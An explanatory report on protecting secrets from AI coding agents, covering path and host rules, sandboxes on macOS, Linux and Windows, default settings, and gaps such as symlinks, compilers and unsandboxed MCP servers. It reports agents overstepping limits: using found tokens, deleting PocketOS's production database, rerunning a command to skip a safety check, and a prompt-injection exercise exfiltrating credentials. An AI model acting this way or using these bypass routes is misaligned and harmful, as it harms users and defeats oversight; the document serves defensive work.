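# How AI agents are kept from secret files and unapproved network hosts: default protections, approval prompts and their gaps

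## What an agent can reach, and what the rules are meant to stop

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software through tools such as a shell for running commands, a file editor and a web client. Developers run agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on their own laptops or on machines in the cloud, for jobs like fixing a bug, updating a library or working out why a program won't start. An agent can't do much of this without reading files and contacting other computers. But the machine it works on usually also holds passwords and access keys, and the agent could upload these over the same connection it uses to download a library.

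Two kinds of rule limit what an agent can reach. A path rule sets which files or folders the agent may read or write, and a host rule sets which network destinations it may contact, usually by domain name. How much either rule protects depends on what the agent could reach without it and which software enforces it.

### From a proposed action to a running program

The model can reach the disk only through a surrounding program called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as the shell and a command to run in it. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model for its next response.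 One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. In Anthropic's product, the harness is called Claude Code and the model inside it is called Claude.

Whatever the agent reads becomes part of the next message to the model. Codex's model runs in the cloud, so a password in a file the agent reads leaves the laptop with that message. Copies can also stay on the laptop, because Claude Code writes every tool result to a plain-text log in the user's home folder, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

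The harness is an ordinary program, so the operating system gives it the rights of the account that started it. Any command the harness starts inherits those rights, as does any program that command starts. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex has the permissions of a real user and can do everything that user can do. Limiting an agent therefore means taking some of those rights away, usually with a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces around what a process can reach. Without one, the operating system applies the same check to an agent opening a key file as to the developer opening it. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) concludes that an agent on a personal laptop can find the login credentials there and use them.

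### The secrets within reach

A credential is a secret that grants access, such as a password, an access key, a token or a private signing key. Credentials build up on developers' machines because command-line tools save logins to spare users from retyping them. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files to remove or clean before giving an agent even read-only access to a folder, and most of the rows below come from that list.

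| Credential | Where it usually sits | What it opens |
| - | - | - |
| SSH keys and other private keys | `~/.ssh`; files ending in `.pem` or `.key` | Servers and code repositories |
| Cloud credentials | `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.azure/`, Google Cloud's credential files | Storage, databases and machines that a company rents |
| Project secrets | `.env` files | The application's own database and outside services |
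| Git passwords and tokens | `~/.git-credentials` | Private source code |
| Package-registry tokens | `.npmrc`, `.pypirc` | The account that publishes a developer's packages |
| Container and cluster logins | `~/.docker/config.json`, `~/.kube/config` | Image registries and Kubernetes clusters |
| Environment variables | The memory of a running shell | Whatever the user or the project has put there |
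| Browser sessions | The browser's profile folder | Websites where the user is logged in |
| Keychain items | The operating system's encrypted store | Saved passwords and tokens |

These aren't equally easy to protect. Most of the saved logins sit in the user's home folder, so a rule that confines the agent to the project folder covers them. That rule doesn't cover the `.env` file, which sits inside the project, where the agent has to work. Path rules don't protect environment variables either, because they aren't files, and *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out that any shell command inherits them automatically. *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026) lists open sessions among the things an ordinary workstation account exposes to an agent. The keychain is harder for an agent to read, because the operating system encrypts its contents and may ask for a password before releasing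 an item.

A table like this also can't list a token that somebody pasted into a script and forgot. It can't list customer records or unpublished code either, because no standard file name identifies them.

### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. User misuse includes both malice and carelessness. For example, an employee might tell the agent to get around a security check they find annoying. Path and host rules restrain that employee only if the employee can't switch them off, so products offer managed settings, which an organisation's administrators control and users can't loosen.

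Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for, even if the model has no hostile aim. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the overeager agent, which understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. For example, it "uses a credential it happened to find". In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens instead of asking for permission. Such a token may belong to a different job and give the agent much wider powers than the task needs.

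In late April 2026, an AI agent was working in the staging environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, hit a credential mismatch. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, it searched the code, found an API token in a file unrelated to its task, and used the token to delete the production database and its backups. The company's customers had a 30-hour crisis. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* adds that the token had broad permissions.

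External attackers reach the agent through what it reads or through the software around it. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the agent reads to steer it away from what its user wants. For instance, a README file in a downloaded project might contain an instruction to collect access keys and send them to an outside address. Sending data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. Prompt injection works because agents can't reliably separate the developer's instructions from instructions hidden in untrusted content, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains. The agent then acts for the attacker with the developer's valid credentials.

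These categories overlap in practice. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague by email into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. This was a single prompt in one company's exercise, so the 96% rate is not an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in general. But a defence that looks for actions against the user's wishes would miss any attack of this kind, because the instruction comes from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the theft, either a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach or a network control that blocks the upload regardless of intent.

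The main argument for path and host rules is that they work the same way whether the user, the model or a stranger is at fault, so nobody has to work out which before a rule applies.

### Allow, ask, block

A policy can allow a request, refuse it or send it to an approver. OpenAI's own network policy for Codex does all three. According to *Running Codex safely*, it allows expected destinations, blocks those the company doesn't want Codex to reach and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

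Asking the user for approval matters because no list is complete. An allow list blocks any destination it doesn't name, while a deny list lets it through. Many policies mix the two. An example profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets Codex write in the project folder, denies it access to files whose names end in `.env`, and allows connections to a few named domains.

Claude Code checks block rules (named "deny") first, then ask rules, then allow rules. If several rules match, it applies the first one, so a block on `.env` applies even if another rule allows the whole folder.

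How well "ask" protects depends on who answers. The approver may be the user, who may have stopped reading permission prompts closely after the first few dozen (approval fatigue). It may also be a model. Claude Code's terminal sessions now start in a mode in which most actions are reviewed by an approval classifier, a model that decides in the user's place.

### The agent's own program and the operating system

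A developer can write "never open the `.env` file" into the project's instructions for the agent, but this is only a request to the model. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, such instructions affect what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code permits.

A permission rule is stronger because the harness checks each proposed tool call against the rules before running it, and the model can't override the result. But the check covers only the call, not what the resulting program does. For example, if a rule blocks reads of a certain file, Claude Code won't open the file with its built-in reading tool or run common shell commands that would print it. The rule doesn't stop a Python script that the agent runs from opening the same file.

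A boundary in the operating system applies to the running process and every program it starts, so the system refuses a forbidden read whichever program attempts it. According to Wiesen, the first prototype of Codex on Windows had no such boundary for network access. It changed settings that common tools use, so that their traffic went to a dead address. This caught a lot of ordinary traffic but was only "advisory", in Wiesen's word, because a program could ignore the settings and open a connection directly. The version that OpenAI shipped runs offline commands under a separate Windows account, and the Windows firewall blocks all outbound traffic from that account.

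Operating-system enforcement also has gaps, because makers apply it to only some of an agent's tools. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in file and web tools run outside it, and so do MCP servers, which are separate programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic notes that local MCP servers have the user's full access. Bolin mentions that Codex doesn't sandbox tools from MCP servers either. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

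An agent can reach a file in at least two ways, through its file tool and through shell commands, so it matters where the developer writes the rule. In Claude Code, a block written as a permission rule also applies in the sandbox when the sandbox is on. A block written only in the sandbox's settings stops shell commands, but the file tool can still open the file. Security engineers call covering every route "complete mediation".

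### One repair job, step by step

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a deployment that failed overnight. The developer has chosen Manual mode, in which questions go to the user. They have also turned on the sandbox, which is off by default, and left on prompts for sandboxed commands.

The agent first opens the deployment log and the deployment script, both in the project folder, where Claude Code doesn't ask before a read. The log shows that the cloud provider rejected a login, so the agent requests the project's `.env` file. That file is in the same folder, so the read goes through unless a path rule blocks it. The agent then tries to read the cloud credential file in the home folder. This read needs approval because the file is outside the project and, according to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, only reads within the working folders skip approval.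 The harness has made every decision so far. The sandbox isn't involved because the agent is using the file tool.

The agent then proposes to run the deployment script, a permission prompt shows the command, and the developer approves it. The script starts several other programs, one of which opens the cloud credential file. No prompt appears for this read because no tool call names the file. Only the sandbox could block it, but by default the sandbox lets commands read credential files, so the developer would have had to add a rule blocking that path.

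Suppose the developer did add the rule. The deployment fails again because the script needs that credential, and the rule applies to every sandboxed command, even legitimate ones. One solution is a credential broker, a component outside the agent's environment that adds the real credential to approved requests.

If the script gets its credential, it makes a network request. A sandboxed command cannot reach the network directly, so its traffic goes through an egress proxy, a program that checks each destination's name against the host rules. The cloud provider is on the allow list, so the proxy allows the connection. If a command tries to upload the log to a site that no rule covers, the command waits while Claude Code asks the developer. The proxy's list does not apply to the agent's built-in web tool; a permission rule for that tool controls its requests instead.

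Some harmful actions break neither a path rule nor a host rule. In another case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment command failed a safety check and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. Path and host rules wouldn't stop the retry, since it can use the same files and the same host. The call that deleted PocketOS's database went to the company's own infrastructure provider with a token that the provider accepted. A sandbox can protect the developer's machine and still leave remote services open to misuse through valid credentials.

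## What must be true for a file or network rule to work

A secret is stolen only if a program reads it and its contents then reach an outside machine. Blocking either step prevents the theft, which is why Anthropic concluded that a file boundary or a network control would have stopped the credential theft in its internal exercise. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a model with malicious behaviour trained into it. If that model runs locally with no network connection, it cannot contact an outside machine.

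Both the file rule and the network rule are necessary, because an agent can do a lot of damage without stealing anything, and a gap in one rule can undo the other.

### Reading a secret and reaching a host

A coding agent needs write access to its project folder. Even with only that access, it can do the following under each combination of the two rules.

| | An outside host is reachable | No outside host is reachable |
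| - | - | - |
| The secret is readable | Send the secret out, or use it on the service it opens | Pass the secret to the model's provider, or copy it into a file that somebody later publishes |
| The secret is not readable | Upload other files, download harmful software, or act through logins that are already open | Delete or corrupt the files it can write to |

When an agent can read a secret and reach a host, the secret can be stolen. The agent can also use the secret to access the service it belongs to, as happened at PocketOS.

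Blocking network access for the agent's commands doesn't block the agent's own connection to a cloud model, so a secret that the agent reads still reaches the model's provider. A company that uses a cloud model has already accepted sending the provider its ordinary source code, but it may hold other code under a licence that forbids sharing it. A secret can also leak later if, for example, the agent copies a password into a configuration file while fixing a bug and the developer then publishes the project.

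Hiding a secret while leaving the network open protects only that secret. The agent can still upload the source code it is working on, and it may be able to use a key it can't read. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) mentions background programs that hold a user's login keys and take requests through a local socket. A command can use a key this way without opening the key file. An allowed host can also receive stolen data if it accepts uploads, and Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can allow exfiltration.

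An agent that can reach neither secrets nor the network can still destroy work. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), list three kinds of security violation: releasing information, modifying it, and denying an authorised user the use of it. An intruder can do the last two without seeing the information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects complaints from users of AI agents. One user asked Claude Code to reorganise a project's saved history, and it deleted all the changes that weren't yet ready to save, restored old versions, and then deleted everything again. In another case, Anthropic's Cowork copied empty cloud placeholders instead of the real files, then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. Rules on secrets and hosts don't prevent such losses, because the agents could already write to the files. The complaints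 don't indicate how common this damage is.

Write access can also let an agent bypass a network rule. Anthropic notes that without file isolation, a compromised agent could plant a backdoor in system files to gain network access. For example, if the agent can change a file that the terminal runs at startup, the instructions it plants there will run outside the sandbox the next time the developer opens a terminal, with access to the developer's files and network connection. Restricting the agent to the project folder doesn't fully solve this. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) points out that editors run tasks defined in a project's settings when somebody opens the folder, and that other tools apply configuration files they find there. So the path rules have to cover some writes inside the project as well as reads outside it.

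### Every route needs a check

A rule that controls one route to a file does not control the others, so protection requires complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder write, "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They call this the main foundation of a protection system and apply it to startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use. They also advise caution when a system remembers an earlier decision, because the authority behind it may have changed. An agent's harness remembers a decision in this way when it saves an "always allow" answer.

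The idea is a little older than their paper. Saltzer's *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (1973) gives the same sentence as one of seven design principles behind Multics, a shared computer system at MIT. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) proposed a "reference monitor" to the US Air Force, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what the user may do. Anderson required that nobody could tamper with it, that it always ran, and that it was small enough to analyse and test completely.

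Anderson also explained that any program that skips the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. The report's example was a Honeywell computer that stopped checking memory limits while its operating system worked on a user's behalf. The whole operating system then had to be trustworthy, but with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to analyse completely. Coding agents have the same problem with MCP servers that run outside the sandbox, because a file that such a server can read is only as safe as the server's code.

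*CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a system in which an agent's action needs a valid permit, and its test program includes a direct path that avoids the permit check. When the experimenters switched off mediation, the forbidden action went through, although every check on the normal path still worked. The experiment didn't involve a language model. It confirms what logic already implies, that correct checks on one path can't protect another.

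Joshi turned the principle into a test for agent harnesses. To pass, a harness must hide the standard locations of saved logins from shell commands and every built-in file tool, in every mode. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, failed the test. This is one developer's assessment of one product, but a single unchecked route is enough to show that mediation is incomplete.

Proving that mediation is complete is much harder. Saltzer and Schroeder call the prevention of all unauthorised use a "negative" requirement, because a designer has to show that they anticipated every possible threat. Anderson made a similar point about teams that try to break into a system. They can find flaws, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the system is secure.

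### When a new secret appears

Suppose a developer writes a deny list that covers SSH keys, cloud credentials and `.env` files. Later they install a tool that saves its access token in its own folder. The deny list doesn't cover that folder, so the agent can read the token. No error or warning appears, so the developer has no reason to look for the gap.

If an allow list names only the project folder, the agent can't read a new token saved elsewhere. A job that needs the token fails, and the developer finds out at once. An allow list of hosts likewise blocks a new file-sharing site, and a job that needs the site fails in the same way.

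Saltzer and Schroeder call it "fail-safe defaults" when a system bases access on permission rather than exclusion, and they credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. This is safer because a mistake in a permission-based system tends to refuse access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in an exclusion-based system tends to allow access and may "go unnoticed in normal use". Such mistakes are common in deny lists for agents' shell commands. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) examined 1,709 of these lists from GitHub and found that 69.0–98.6% couldn't fully block the operations they targeted.

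An allow list breaks some legitimate work. Joshi reports that a sandbox which blocks everything by default interferes with looking up network addresses, using databases and communicating with containers. Each failure pushes the developer to add an exception. Docker, a common tool for running software in containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running it outside. Docker then works, but the sandbox doesn't check what the agent does through it.

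Even the designers of Multics broke the rule against exclusion by letting a user share a file with a whole group except one named person. Saltzer admitted this in a footnote and explained that listing everybody else seemed "clumsy".

An allow list also doesn't protect secrets inside the area it opens. To hide a project's `.env` file, a developer has to add a deny rule within the allowed folder, and a rule on that name may miss a backup copy saved under a slightly different one, as is usual with deny lists. Joshi distinguishes secrets identified by location, such as a folder of login keys, from secrets identified by name, such as `.env` files. Hiding a standard folder of login keys disrupts relatively little work, but hiding everything with a suspicious name can stop a project from running.

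### A path is a name for a file

A path rule checks a file's name, but the secret is in the file's contents. Commey traces many attacks on coding agents to this difference. In these attacks, a check approves a name, and a later step connects that name to something else.

A check that compares only the text of a path can miss a protected file, because one file can have several names. A symbolic link is a small file that redirects to another path, so `notes.txt` can lead to `.env`. A hard link is a second name for the same stored contents. On a Mac with default settings, `.ENV` and `.env` are the same file. A path can also lead to a different file than the one checked if another program replaces the file or its folder before it is opened.

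Operating-system boundaries handle some of these cases better because they act when a program opens the file. But Joshi notes that their rules still identify files by path, so a program may be able to move a protected file into an open folder and read it there under a new name, or read it through an existing hard link. Joshi therefore recommends that a sandbox also block creating, renaming and removing the protected path and the folders above it, but marks this advice as "believed" rather than tested because nobody had confirmed it as a whole. Commey built a confinement system that works out which file a name refers to and then checks the file itself.

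Host rules depend on names too. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox allows or blocks each connection based on the host name the requesting program supplies, and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that a program could use this to reach a host outside the allow list.

Even when a rule identifies the right file, it does not cover copies of the file's contents elsewhere. A version-control system keeps copies of every file it tracks, and programs that have good reason to read a secret can also reproduce it. For instance, an application that reads its database password at startup may print it in an error message, which the agent then reads while looking for the bug. Saltzer and Schroeder described control over information after its release as a separate and more demanding kind of protection, and in 1975 they found it rare and incomplete.

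### Code the compiler may read and the agent may not

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a project where this problem was unavoidable. Roy, a researcher at the University of Iowa, uses Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. The agent edits the program, compiles it, and uses the compiler's error messages to correct its edits. Programs like this usually combine open-source code with a research group's own models of materials and chemical reactions. Those models may be unpublished, or under a licence that lets the group publish results but not the algorithms. The compiler needs these files to build the program, but the agent shouldn't read them, because their contents would then leave the machine.

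The setup included four mechanisms for controlling the agent's access to files. The agent ran in a container, an isolated environment that determined its user account and which folders it could see. The container didn't keep the agent from the protected files, because they were inside the project folder that it needed. The agent also had a written instruction not to read the files, but the instruction couldn't block access. The harness applied permission rules to the text of commands and to paths, and its sandbox applied rules to paths.

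Roy then listed fifteen ways the contents could reach the agent and worked out which mechanism covered each. Three of the ways come from Garfinkel, who warned in *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) that security tools can overlook indirect paths to a resource.

| Type of route | Number of routes | Permission rules | Sandbox |
| - | - | - | - |
| Ordinary reading commands that the deny list names | 2 | Cover | Covers |
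| Shell reads whose wording the deny list doesn't match | 7 | Don't cover | Covers |
| The agent's built-in file tool | 1 | Cover | Doesn't cover |
| Permitted build and version-control programs that can reproduce the file | 3 | Don't cover | Doesn't cover |
| An MCP server, or a script that the harness runs automatically | 2 | Don't cover | Doesn't cover |

The permission rules and the sandbox each cover something the other misses, so using both is better than using one. Even with both, five routes remain open, and Roy considers the compiler the most important. The compiler must be able to open the protected files, and it can print a file in full as well as build the program. A rule that permits the compiler by name permits both uses. Version control is also open because it holds earlier copies of the protected files, which the agent can request without using the blocked paths.

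Roy tested only two of the fifteen routes, in a decoy folder, and the harness refused both. The rest of the table is inferred from the rules, the vendor's documentation and how shells work, and no second person checked the classification. The table is good evidence that the deployment has gaps, because a route is open if no rule applies to it. It doesn't show how often an agent would use an open route. Five of the fifteen routes are open, but that doesn't mean a third of attacks would succeed, since an agent might use some routes far more often than others. Matsuoka likewise distinguishes showing that each part of an attack is feasible from estimating how common the attack is.

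Roy's usage records can't fill that gap because they contain only refused commands, so a read that slipped past the rules wouldn't appear in them. Over seven weeks of ordinary work, the harness refused 64 commands, and Roy classed only four as involving a protected target. In 54 cases, the agent had chained several commands together, and the harness refused the whole chain although only one command contained something the rules guarded against.

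Over five weeks, the deny list grew from 14 rules to 586 while protecting the same two targets, a folder and a single file. The list still had gaps after three revisions, when it might have looked nearly complete. Those revisions added 118, 13 and then 4 new command names. The fourth added no new names, but it added 30 rules because fifteen commands already on the list had a rule for the folder and none for the file. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory of protected targets, which fixes that particular mistake.

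More rules of this kind can't stop the agent from reading a file through the compiler, however, because none of them depends on which program is reading or why. According to Roy, an adequate check would act when a program opens the file and identify the program that will use the contents. Permission for the compiler wouldn't pass to other programs it starts, and the agent couldn't gain access just by starting the compiler. The check would also limit what the compiler could return. Roy found no existing system that prevents the agent from gaining access by starting the permitted program.

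An administrator can partly solve this with SELinux, a Linux kernel feature that can give the compiler and the agent different access to the same file. An ordinary user can't install an SELinux policy, so Roy proposes a broker. The protected files go under a second user account, outside the agent's file system. To request a build, the agent names only a version of its own code. The broker runs build instructions that the agent can't edit, then returns only what the agent needs to continue.

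Deciding what the broker should return is difficult. If it reports only success or failure, the agent can't see which line to fix, which hampers the cycle of editing and rebuilding that was the reason for using an agent. If it returns the compiler's error messages, those may quote lines from the protected files. A person also has to take over maintaining the build instructions. Roy recommends the broker for protected files that are stable and separate from the code the agent edits, but not for files still under development. Roy's own project still uses the original mechanisms. Roy accepts that error messages may quote protected lines and hasn't closed the compiler route.

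## Which secret files products protect by default

A developer who installs Claude Code or Codex and changes nothing gets little protection for saved passwords and keys. Codex limits where the agent's commands can write, and Claude Code does the same once the user turns on its sandbox, but both leave reading open. According to Anthropic's settings reference of 28 November 2026, Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so shell commands can read `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws/credentials` and the project's `.env` file until someone blocks access. Wiesen reports that Codex can read files almost anywhere by default.

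These defaults come from the makers' documentation, which is good evidence of what a new user is supposed to get but weaker evidence of what an installed copy does. Some of the rules changed during 2026, and an older version may still follow the old ones.

### What a new user gets

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so the program's own checks are the only limits. In Manual mode, the file tool needs approval to read outside the project. Edits and most shell commands also need approval, according to Anthropic's permissions guide of 25 November 2026.

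The exception is a built-in set of read-only commands, including the usual ones for listing, printing and searching files. These run without a prompt in every mode, although in auto mode the approval classifier may review them first. Anthropic names one setting, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, that changes this for paths outside the working folders. Without that setting, Anthropic's wording implies that the file tool has to ask before it opens a key file in the home folder, but a shell command can print the same file without asking.

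If the user turns the sandbox on, shell commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can still read the whole computer except for "certain denied directories", and Anthropic warns in its sandbox guide of 21 October 2026 that the files they can read include credential files.

Turning on the sandbox can make a secret easier for the agent to read. By default, Claude Code then stops asking for approval of most shell commands, because the sandbox limits what they can do. If the agent writes a script that opens the cloud credential file, a developer in Manual mode without the sandbox would see a prompt before the script ran. With the sandbox on and no path rule for that file, the script reads the credential without a prompt. The sandbox does limit network access, which makes the credential harder to send anywhere. A user who wants that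 limit but doesn't want the file read without a prompt has to add a path rule or keep the prompts on.

Codex starts with its sandbox on. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood on 7 June 2026, commands can write to the project folder and to temporary folders such as `/tmp`, and they have no network access. Codex recommends this mode for folders under version control and a read-only mode for other folders. In read-only mode, edits and commands need approval, but the mode doesn't stop the agent from reading secret files.

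Both products come with a list of protected paths, but these lists only block writing. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its own settings files, shell startup files, the editor folders `.vscode` and `.idea`, and parts of `.git`, even inside the project, and no allow rule can override this. Codex makes the project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only. These lists guard against the planted instructions that Commey described. The makers could ship a similar list of paths that agents can't read, since `~/.ssh` is as standard a location as `.git`.

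Anthropic also publishes the software behind Claude Code's sandbox as a separate package, the sandbox runtime, which can wrap any program. Its write default is much stricter. According to Anthropic's guide to isolated environments, dated 19 November 2026, the runtime can write only to a few folders of its own, such as one for logs, until the user allows more. The user must allow even the project folder. The guide doesn't give a default for reading.

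Cloud versions avoid much of the problem because the developer's home folder isn't there. Codex cloud runs in containers that OpenAI manages, with no access to the user's machine, and a cloud session of Claude Code runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. The agent can still read whatever the user puts into that environment, including a `.env` file saved with the code.

### Why the makers leave reading open

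Programs read far more files than they change, so a rule that blocks too many reads stops ordinary work. A compiler reads libraries from system folders, Git reads the user's settings from the home folder, and a package manager reads its cache. On Linux, Git may also need a key file in `~/.ssh` to reach a private repository, and Anthropic lists blocking that folder as one reason the connection may fail. When a Codex user on a Mac restricts reading, Codex can still allow reads from selected system locations to keep common tools working.

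Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, Wiesen writes, users there had to either approve nearly every command, "even reads", or give Codex full access. OpenAI wanted something between the two. It considered AppContainer, a sandbox built into Windows, but AppContainer suits programs whose needs can be listed in advance. Codex's needs can't be, because it runs shells, Git, Python and whatever else the agent chooses.

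Anthropic's main argument for sandboxing is also that it reduces prompts. When it introduced the feature, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. This helps because users who see fewer prompts may read each one more carefully, but the figure doesn't measure whether sandboxing kept secrets safe.

These are good reasons to let commands read system libraries and programming tools, but weaker reasons to let every command read every saved login. Most jobs don't need the cloud credential file, and a developer could approve access for those that do. Blocking these logins by default would break some deployments and Git connections, and the makers would have to explain each failure to users who hadn't asked for the rule.

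When a product lets an agent read files freely, keeping secrets safe depends on the network rules. A leak is also harder to repair than a bad edit, because version control can restore a changed file, but a company has to replace a leaked key and find out who used it.

### How macOS enforces a file rule

On a Mac, both products use Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the operating system. Codex writes a profile that describes what a command may do in the chosen mode, then starts the command through `sandbox-exec`, a system program that applies the profile. If the command tries to open or change a file in a way the profile forbids, the operating system refuses the attempt.

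Seatbelt resolves symbolic links before it checks a path. Anthropic gives the example of `/tmp`, which on a Mac is a symbolic link to `/private/tmp`, so a user who wants to allow writing there has to name `/private/tmp`. Seatbelt also checks each write as it happens, so the runtime's built-in protections cover a repository that the agent creates during a session.

Any program that the command starts runs under the same profile. An agent's shell command usually starts other programs, so the limits would be almost useless if they applied only to the command itself. The deployment script in the earlier example could then have avoided the limits by starting a second script.

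### How Linux enforces it

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command with its own view of the file system. Bubblewrap can make the whole disk read-only in that view and then make the project folder writable. It can also hide a secret file or folder by covering it with an empty one. The command can't change this view, and any program it starts gets the same view.

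Bubblewrap builds the view before the command runs, so files that appear later may be left unprotected. According to Anthropic, the runtime on Linux lists write-protected paths only once, at launch. The list reliably covers the top level of the project folder, and the runtime does a quick search for similar files further down. The list doesn't cover a repository that the agent downloads later in the session, so Anthropic advises users to review anything an unattended session created.

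Claude Code's own sandbox has a related difficulty with protected files that don't exist yet. To block them, it creates an empty read-only file at the protected path while a command runs, then removes it. If something kills the session before the cleanup, the empty file remains and can stop Claude Code from saving its settings.

On Linux, Codex previously used Landlock to limit file access and seccomp to block network access, according to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). With Landlock, a process lists the file access it needs, and the kernel denies all other file access to that process and any programs it starts. Seccomp filters the requests that a program can make to the kernel. Since version 0.115, Codex has used bubblewrap instead of Landlock, but it still uses seccomp.

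### How Windows enforces it

Windows attaches a token to every running process, which records the user it runs as and what that user may do. Codex starts commands with a "write-restricted" token, which makes Windows check each write twice. Wiesen describes the steps:

1. Codex creates an artificial identity called `sandbox-write`, which belongs to no real person.
2. It gives this identity permission to write in the project folder, but not in `.git`, `.codex` or `.agents`.
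3. It starts the command with a token that lists `sandbox-write`, the current login session and the general group "Everyone".
4. When the command tries to write, Windows checks that the user account has permission. It then checks that at least one identity on the list has permission too.

When a command tries to change a file in the developer's Documents folder, Windows normally blocks it because none of the listed identities has permission, even if the user account does. To read the same file, the command needs only the account's permission, so this method adds no restriction on reading.

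OpenAI later moved Codex's sandboxed commands to separate Windows accounts so that the firewall could recognise them. By default, one Windows user can't read another's profile folder, where most saved logins are stored. But Codex's setup program gives the new accounts read access to the developer's profile folder, along with the folders for Windows and installed programs, because OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to read whatever the real user could read. Codex does encrypt the new accounts' own passwords and store them where those accounts can't read them.

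Setting up the separate accounts requires administrator rights. OpenAI offers a fallback that runs commands with a restricted token based on the developer's own account. Claude Code has no sandbox for commands that run directly on Windows, so its users need WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, or a container.

On all three systems, a program's limits also apply to any programs it starts, but not to programs already running outside the sandbox. If a restricted command can send a request to one of those outside programs, that program carries it out with its own rights. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's local socket effectively gives a command access to the whole machine. For similar reasons, Claude Code's sandbox on the Mac blocks the messages applications use to control each other. On Linux, the sandbox blocks local sockets only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter.

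### Hiding the home folder

A user can reverse the reading default by blocking the home folder and then reopening the project. Anthropic published this example in its sandbox guide in May 2026:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The entry `~/` means the user's home folder. The dot means the project folder if the developer saves these lines in the project's settings file, `.claude/settings.json`. If the project is in `~/shop`, a file such as `~/shop/main.py` matches both entries, so the result depends on which entry takes precedence.

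In May 2026, an `allowRead` entry took precedence over a `denyRead` entry that covered the same file. By 21 October, Anthropic had changed the rule so that the entry with the narrower path applied. Both rules give the same result for this example, but they differ if the developer also adds `./.env` to `denyRead` to hide the project's `.env` file. Under the May rule, that file would have stayed readable.

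| File | Entries that match | Result under the May rule | Result under the October rule |
| - | - | - | - |
| `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Block `~/` | Blocked | Blocked |
| `~/shop/main.py` | Block `~/`, allow `.` | Readable | Readable |
| `~/shop/.env` | Block `~/`, allow `.`, block `./.env` | Readable | Blocked |
| A library in `/usr/lib` | None | Readable | Readable |

Judging by their wording, the May and October rules treat a block on `.env` differently. Under the May rule, the block would have had no effect on shell commands, because the project folder was on the allow list. Under the October rule, the block would apply, as most people would expect. Guides written for the earlier rule can now mislead. For example, the University of Vermont's guide, updated on 31 August 2026, tells administrators that `allowRead` takes precedence over `denyRead`.

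If the developer instead saves the same lines in the user settings file in `~/.claude`, the dot refers to `~/.claude`. Shell commands can then read Claude Code's own configuration folder but not the project.

### When several settings files disagree

Claude Code combines the path entries from an organisation's managed settings, the user's settings and the project's settings, so an entry in one file doesn't replace the entries in another. If a company blocks `~/.aws` in its managed settings and a developer adds `~/.aws/config` to `allowRead`, shell commands can read that file because the developer's path is narrower. An administrator can prevent this by setting `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore `allowRead` entries from outside the managed settings.

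With permission rules, by contrast, a block in any settings file overrides an allow rule in any other, however narrow the allow rule is, so an administrator who knows only one system could easily misjudge the other.

Claude Code has a third list for credentials, `sandbox.credentials`, which is empty by default. Any settings file can add a block to it, but none can remove a block that another file added. This makes it a better place than `denyRead` for a company's most important secrets.

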